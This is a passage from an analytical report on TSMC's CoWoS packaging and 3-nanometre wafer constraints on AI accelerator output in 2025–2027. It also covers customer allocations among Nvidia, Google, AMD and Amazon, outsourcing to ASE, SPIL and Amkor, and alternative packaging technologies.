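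Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by 20 percent, which also suggests that the shortage continued. TSMC has not announced an increase, and higher costs could also be a reason for one. Huang said in January that price rises in recent years had only just covered the higher cost of equipment, materials and labour.

### Was packaging really the limit?

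An accelerator needs a logic chip, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits output. A designer with enough logic chips for 100 accelerators, HBM for 90 and packaging for 80 can ship 80. If TSMC then provides 20 percent more packaging, enough for 96, the designer can ship only 90, because HBM is now the limit.

For 2025, the evidence points mostly to a shortage of packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI chip designers used most of the CoWoS capacity but only a small part of advanced logic production. That comparison overstates how plentiful logic wafers were, because makers of phones, PCs and other products wanted much of the rest.

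Logic wafers were already scarce. In July 2025 Wei said that TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity, then its most advanced in volume production, would stay very tight for a couple of years. The 5-nanometre lines were also full. TSMC said it was using 7-nanometre capacity to support 5-nanometre production while converting 5-nanometre lines to 3-nanometre. It could do this because neighbouring generations share 85 to 90 percent of their tools. Many AI chips still used the 4-nanometre process, part of the 5-nanometre family, and Wei expected them to move to 3-nanometre within about two years. They would then compete with high-end smartphone chips for the same wafers.

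The evidence that wafers were the main limit grew stronger in 2026. Cloud companies told Wei that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that it came before electricity, according to TSMC. "Silicon" could include packaging, but TSMC's next decision was about wafers. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process generation once that generation reaches its planned size. In April it made an exception for 3-nanometre, as TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) records, with new production due to start in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half and in Japan in 2028. On the same call, Hariharan said TSMC's customers were all calling wafers the biggest constraint. SemiAnalysis, which published Patel and colleagues' 2023 article on CoWoS, also argued in 2026 that 3-nanometre wafers had become a main constraint.

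Server processors, which use the same leading-edge processes as accelerators, added to the competition for wafers. In July TSMC said it was working with customers to balance wafers between the two types of chip.

The available estimates also suggest that wafers were scarcer than CoWoS capacity. In July 2026 Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank told Wei that analysts assumed demand for 3-nanometre and newer processes was 30 to 50 percent above supply. That is a shortfall of 23 to 33 percent of demand, compared with the 20 percent that Economic Daily News gave for CoWoS. But TSMC did not confirm Sanders's figures, and the newspaper may have calculated its percentage differently.

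Wei's remarks on that call support the opposite view. Wei said that packaging was still short and "the gap is bigger", but did not make clear whether this meant bigger than before or bigger than the gap in wafers. Wei's reason for welcoming Intel's packaging is more informative. Wei said that it would let customers package more of their processors and so help TSMC sell more wafers, which could happen only if some customers are limited by packaging and not just by wafer supply.

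CoWoS capacity and the supply of 3-nanometre wafers were probably both limits in 2026, but for different customers. A designer whose chips use an older process but need a very large package would run short of CoWoS first. One that had just moved to 3-nanometre might have enough packaging capacity but too few wafers to use it.

There is less evidence about HBM. Wei put memory makers' margins at 86 percent, and high margins usually mean that supply is short. But those margins cover all kinds of memory, so they do not show that HBM ran out before packaging or wafers. TSMC lists HBM base dies, the controllers at the bottom of each stack, among the products that use its 3-nanometre process, so a shortage of those wafers can also limit HBM supply.

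The wafer shortage will probably take longer to fix than the CoWoS shortage. At the October 2026 earnings call, Wei said that the gap in wafers was still large and that it was impossible to tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their requests, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, but 张 gives the first half of 2028 as the start of production. A new fab takes two to three years to build, much longer than it takes to get packaging machines once a building is ready. Wei based his hope of a narrower gap in 2028–2029 on these fab construction times, so the CoWoS shortage could ease sooner. If it does, wafers would limit accelerator output in 2027, and each additional CoWoS line would yield fewer extra accelerators than its capacity suggests.

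## Who received the capacity, and what went to outside packaging firms?

Nvidia receives about 60 percent of the world's CoWoS wafers by most estimates. Google is second, though many lists count its chips under Broadcom. Outside packaging firms at first handled mainly the final stage of the process. By 2026 they were taking on whole packages, some for customers who bypass TSMC's packaging lines.

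### Nvidia's share

In April 2024 TrendForce expected Nvidia's demand to make up more than half of TSMC's planned 2025 capacity. In March 2025 it estimated Nvidia's share of that year's total CoWoS demand at over 60 percent. The two estimates are compatible, but the first is a share of TSMC's capacity and the second is a share of all customers' demand.

Finer splits come from banks and supply-chain reports. At Morgan Stanley, Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain*, estimated how many wafers each customer would use, in thousands:

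| Listed customer | 2025 | 2026 | 2026, outside TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 425 | 875 | 165 |
| Broadcom | 85 | 290 | 30 |
| AMD | 60 | 130 | 50 |
| Amazon (via Annapurna and Alchip) | 65 | 88 | 30 |
| MediaTek | – | 40 | 0 |
| Marvell | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| All customers | 690 | 1,479 | 275 |

The bank calls these numbers "demand" in one place and "allocation" in another. They are probably its estimates of what each customer will receive, since the totals are close to the capacity the bank expects.

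A widely repeated split of total demand for 2025 gives Nvidia 63 percent, Broadcom 13 percent, and AMD and Marvell 8 percent each. SemiMedia's *TSMC to expand monthly CoWoS capacity to 70,000 wafers in 2025* (2025) credits the split only to "industry insights". The article's capacity range for 2026 matches the one the newsletter SEMI VISION published in December 2024, so the split probably came from there too. It may have originated with Morgan Stanley, which also lists Xilinx separately from its owner, AMD. The split also gives 3 percent to Amazon Web Services and "AI chipmakers". The second name looks like a misreading of Alchip, a Taiwanese firm that helps Amazon design chips.

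Morgan Stanley's later figures for 2025 are close to that split for Nvidia (62 percent), Broadcom (12 percent) and AMD (9 percent). But if the bank was the original source of the split, the match doesn't independently confirm it. In the later figures, Marvell has 2 percent instead of 8, and Annapurna, Amazon's in-house design unit, has 9 percent. Some of Marvell's earlier share may have been relabelled as Annapurna's, because Marvell has worked on Amazon's Trainium accelerators.

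TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Sees CoWoS Order Surge* (2025) cites an Economic Daily News report that Nvidia had secured over 70 percent of TSMC's CoWoS-L capacity for 2025. If CoWoS-L made up 60 percent of TSMC's total CoWoS capacity, Nvidia's CoWoS-L bookings were about 42 percent of that total. Any CoWoS-S wafers for Nvidia's older chips would add to this share.

Early estimates of Nvidia's share may have been too high. In August 2023 JPMorgan put it at 60 percent of that year's demand, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Surges at TSMC* (2023). Morgan Stanley's table now gives 45 percent for 2023.

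### The booking for 2026

In August 2026 TrendForce's news desk relayed a claim from Mydrivers that Nvidia had reserved 800,000 to 850,000 of TSMC's CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of the year's capacity. The claim seems to have started in December 2025 at DIGITIMES, where Chen and Chen's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* cited semiconductor equipment suppliers. These suppliers know which machines TSMC orders, but presumably hear about Nvidia's bookings only indirectly.

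The booking would be 62 to 65 percent of a yearly capacity of about 1.3 million wafers. "More than half" is accurate but an odd description of nearly two thirds. The phrase may come from multiplying the year-end rate of 130,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by twelve, which gives 1.56 to 1.68 million. The midpoint of the booking range is 51 percent of the midpoint of that range.

The booking could also include wafers that other firms package for Nvidia. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to use 875,000 wafers in 2026, but only 680,000 of them at TSMC, or 52 percent of 1.3 million. The bank assigns another 165,000 to outside firms and does not explain the remaining 30,000. Nvidia's share of TSMC's own capacity could therefore be anywhere from about 52 to 65 percent.

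In July 2025, Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to need 595,000 of one million CoWoS wafers in 2026, or 60 percent, according to SemiMedia. By May 2026, the bank had raised its estimate of Nvidia's wafers by 47 percent, but Nvidia's estimated share was almost unchanged at 59 percent.

### Whose chips does Broadcom's share represent?

Broadcom turns other companies' chip designs into products that TSMC can manufacture, and Google is its largest customer for this work. Of the 290,000 wafers that Morgan Stanley lists under Broadcom for 2026, 225,000 are for Google's TPU accelerators. Google gets another 40,000 through MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer that works on a different TPU. This brings Google to 265,000 wafers, or 18 percent of the world total.

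Forecasts can list the same chips under either Google or Broadcom. A summary of Morgan Stanley's 2026 forecasts on the investment platform Longport lists Broadcom but not Google among the users of CoWoS, with 18 percent. For AI chip logic wafers, it lists Google but not Broadcom, with 22 percent. Both figures mostly refer to the same TPUs.

Amazon's chips are spread even more widely. Morgan Stanley expects Trainium to need 100,000 wafers in 2026, but the two Amazon entries in its table total 88,000. The other 12,000 are probably listed under Marvell, which has exactly 12,000 wafers of CoWoS-R at TSMC. Epoch AI avoids the problem by assigning TPUs to Google and Trainium to Amazon, whichever design partner placed the order.

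A company's share of wafers can also differ from its share of chips, because the number of chips per wafer varies. Morgan Stanley assumes that one wafer holds 27 of Nvidia's older H200s but only 8 of its new Rubin R200s. It therefore expects about as many Rubins from 260,000 wafers (2.08 million) as H200s from 75,000 wafers (2.03 million). Across all the accelerators for which the bank gives both wafer and chip numbers, Nvidia has 62 percent of the wafers and 59 percent of the chips, while Google has 23 percent of the wafers and 25 percent of the chips.

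### The expected shift in 2027

Yang reported that in August 2026 Morgan Stanley expected AMD's share of CoWoS to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* gives figures that probably come from the same forecast, since its 2026 numbers for AMD match the bank's. AMD's use would rise from 130,000 wafers to 530,000, or from 9 to 20 percent of the total. Nvidia's share would fall from 53.4 to 45.6 percent, but its use would still grow by 57 percent, to about 1.2 million wafers.

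About half of AMD's wafers in 2027 would go to Venice, a server processor, rather than to accelerators. Venice would need 270,000 wafers, up from 50,000 in 2026.

Yang describes this as a shift in TSMC's allocation, but the total of 2.7 million wafers is too large for TSMC alone. In *Taiwan Computex preview*, from late May 2026, Chan, Yen and colleagues expected TSMC's monthly capacity to grow from 120,000 to 200,000 wafers during 2027, and outside firms' capacity to grow from 50,000 to 80,000. If growth were linear, TSMC could process 1.92 million wafers that year and the outside firms 780,000, a total of 2.7 million.

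Much of AMD's gain may therefore come from outside TSMC. In May 2026 Morgan Stanley reported that AMD had raised its Venice bookings for that year from 30,000 to 50,000 wafers, all at ASE and its subsidiary SPIL. If AMD keeps Venice there, its share of the world's CoWoS-type capacity could double while its share at TSMC changes much less.

Google, by contrast, moved toward TSMC in 2026. Morgan Stanley had expected outside firms to package some TPUs, but in May it said that TSMC was winning all the TPU work that uses CoWoS. The bank raised its estimate of MediaTek's wafers at TSMC from 20,000 to 40,000 and removed the 10,000 it had expected at Amkor.

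*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC was adjusting its allocation as customers changed their orders. Amazon had sent more AI chip designs to production, and its chip subsidiary, Annapurna, received more 3-nanometre capacity, which supplies logic wafers. Amazon will need more packaging for the resulting chips, but some of it could come from ASE, to which Morgan Stanley already attributes 30,000 of the 100,000 Trainium wafers.

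### Which steps did TSMC outsource?

An outside firm can do part of the CoWoS process for TSMC under licence, or it can sell a complete package of its own design directly to a chip designer, with TSMC making only the logic wafers. If ASE attaches a finished module to its substrate for TSMC, TSMC's capacity already includes the wafer, so adding ASE's capacity to TSMC's counts it twice. A complete package from ASE, however, adds to the world's supply.

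Most of the early outsourcing was licensed work on the oS stage (attachment to the substrate). TrendForce's news desk, citing the Korean newspaper ETNews, reported that ASE, SPIL and Amkor had long handled this stage, while TSMC outsourced only small volumes of the more demanding CoW work.

Some outside firms did other parts of the process as early as 2023. SPIL and UMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, helped make interposers, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Partners with ASE and Siliconware to Boost CoWoS Packaging Capacities* (2023), which relays a Liberty Times report. JPMorgan expected Amkor to offer CoW capacity, but thought the outside firms would have trouble with the H100 and might mostly package older chips such as the A100.

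TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked* (2025) cites a Commercial Times report that TSMC was outsourcing selected products with simpler wiring layers by December 2025. In March 2026, Zeng (2026) still attributed ASE's growth mainly to oS work (the final stage) and chip testing, and expected full-process packaging to come later.

In August 2026 ETNews reported that TSMC had decided to outsource much more CoW work to ASE and other firms, and that these firms were already ordering production lines and discussing dicing and bonding machines with Korean suppliers. If delivery takes the seven to nine months that Chen reported for TSMC's machines, lines ordered in August would get their equipment between March and May 2027. The ETNews report relies on unnamed sources, but in July TrendForce's news desk had passed on a similar account from Commercial Times, which expected some CoW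 orders to go to ASE.

ASE and SPIL are also building CoW lines that TSMC does not direct. According to a June report by the Taiwanese outlet Mirror Daily, AMD and other customers backed this investment. They would buy logic wafers from TSMC and ship them straight to ASE or SPIL for the whole packaging process. This would help customers that have enough logic wafers but too little CoWoS capacity.

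In June 2023 TrendForce thought Nvidia might turn to Amkor or Samsung for packaging if demand stayed strong. In April 2024 it expected Amkor and Intel to expand cautiously, because they focused on CoWoS-S for Nvidia's H-series while Nvidia was moving to CoWoS-L. It said they might expand faster if they won other orders, such as for cloud companies' custom chips. By April 2026 TrendForce saw SPIL and Amkor benefiting from orders TSMC could not fill.

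The 2023 suggestion was half right. Morgan Stanley expects Amkor to package 135,000 wafers for Nvidia in 2026, but Samsung is not among the suppliers in its table. The condition TrendForce set in 2024 was also met, as ASE and SPIL now have orders for Amazon's custom chips and AMD's server processors.

### How much capacity do outside firms have?

The table compares earlier forecasts with Morgan Stanley's May 2026 figures, which cover Amkor, UMC and ASE together. All figures are in wafers per month.

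| End of | Earlier forecast | Firms covered | Origin | Morgan Stanley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,000 | All except TSMC | Liberty Times | 5,000 |
| 2024 | 5,000 | All except TSMC | Liberty Times | 6,000 |
| 2025 | 17,000 | ASE and Amkor | DIGITIMES | 23,000 |
| 2026 | 20,000–25,000 | ASE | Commercial Times | 50,000 |
| 2027 | – | – | – | 80,000 |

The Commercial Times figure is probably for the end of 2026. The newspaper wrote in December 2025 that ASE would reach 20,000 to 25,000 wafers "by year-end", more than three times its output at the time, and ASE could hardly have tripled its output in three weeks.

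Estimates of capacity at all outside firms at the end of 2026 range from a little over 40,000 wafers a month to 50,000 or more. The lower figure follows from DIGITIMES's forecasts. In June 2025, DIGITIMES expected processes similar to CoWoS to provide about 368,000 wafers in 2026, an average of 31,000 a month. Capacity would have to rise from the 17,000 a month that DIGITIMES had forecast for ASE and Amkor at the end of 2025 to about 44,000 by December 2026 to produce that average.

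Morgan Stanley's 50,000 is higher partly because it is more recent, and perhaps also because it includes UMC, which makes interposers but leaves the packaging to others. JPMorgan expected UMC to have capacity for 5,000 to 6,000 interposer wafers a month by late 2024. Subtracting that capacity would reduce Morgan Stanley's figures to 44,000 to 45,000 for 2026 and 17,000 to 18,000 for 2025, almost the same as DIGITIMES's. But it would also leave Amkor and ASE with almost nothing at the end of 2024, so UMC may have expanded later than planned, or the match with DIGITIMES may be a coincidence.

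The outside firms will probably package far fewer wafers in 2026 than their capacity would allow. If their capacity grew steadily from 23,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, they could process about 438,000 that year, but Morgan Stanley's table lists only 275,000 for them. Possible reasons are that much of the new capacity opens late in the year and that some of it is UMC's interposer lines.

ASE's guidance to investors allows a rough check in dollars. In July 2026, ASE expected revenue from leading-edge packaging and testing to exceed $3.5 billion for the year (Wang, 2026, *ASE sees full-year LEAP revenue topping US$3.5 billion*). It expected that revenue to double in 2027 and raised its 2026 capital spending to $10.5 billion from an original $8.5 billion (Wang, 2026, *ASE lifts 2026 capex to record US$10.5 billion*).

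Morgan Stanley's figures imply that the average capacity of all outside firms will grow by 78 percent in 2027. ASE's forecast of a doubling fits this if ASE grows faster than its competitors. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) also forecasts that ASE and SPIL will overtake Amkor in capacity for the first time in 2027, as server processor orders move to outside firms. But ASE's revenue includes testing and depends on prices, so it cannot confirm a particular wafer count.

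Some of the expansion will come too late to affect these figures. SPIL broke ground in August 2026 on a nearly NT$100 billion plant in Douliu that will start CoWoS work in 2028, according to TrendForce's *ASE’s SPIL Breaks Ground on Nearly TWD 100B Plant in Douliu* (2026). In June, Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC-Amkor alliance jolts packaging map as ASE races to expand* that Amkor had signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC to expand advanced packaging in Arizona.

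### Alternatives to CoWoS

In April 2026 TrendForce named FOEB and EMIB as alternatives to CoWoS that were gaining customers. SPIL's FOEB (fan-out embedded bridge) connects chips through small silicon bridges, much like CoWoS-L. AMD announced in May that it was developing a wafer-based bridge technology with ASE and SPIL.

Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) places the bridges in the substrate and needs no interposer, which makes very large packages cheaper. But TrendForce notes that the small bridges limit bandwidth and that signals take slightly longer than in CoWoS. It therefore expects EMIB to appeal more to designers of custom chips than to GPU makers. Google plans to use it for a TPU in 2027, and Meta is considering it for its own accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* cites SemiAnalysis for a similar account of Google's plans.

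Intel has also started to outsource EMIB work to Amkor's Songdo plant in South Korea, according to an ETNews report relayed by TrendForce's news desk. EMIB uses no interposer wafers, so it can increase the supply of accelerators without adding to CoWoS wafer counts.

The same is true of PiFO, a process from Powertech, Taiwan's second-largest packaging and testing firm. Powertech arranges chips on square panels instead of round wafers. PiFO costs about 30 percent less than CoWoS-L, according to industry sources in an Economic Daily News report cited in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Crunch Reportedly Pushes U.S. AI Chipmakers to Powertech*. Powertech planned to invest a record NT$40 billion in 2026, double its 2025 investment, and had already sold most of its advanced packaging capacity for the year.

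DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts that TSMC will still package 85.8 percent of the 26 million high-end cloud accelerators shipped in 2027, leaving about 3.7 million, or 14 percent, for all other suppliers. On Morgan Stanley's figures, those suppliers would have 29 percent of CoWoS-type capacity at the end of 2027. Their share of capacity would be twice their share of accelerators, probably in large part because they will also package server processors.
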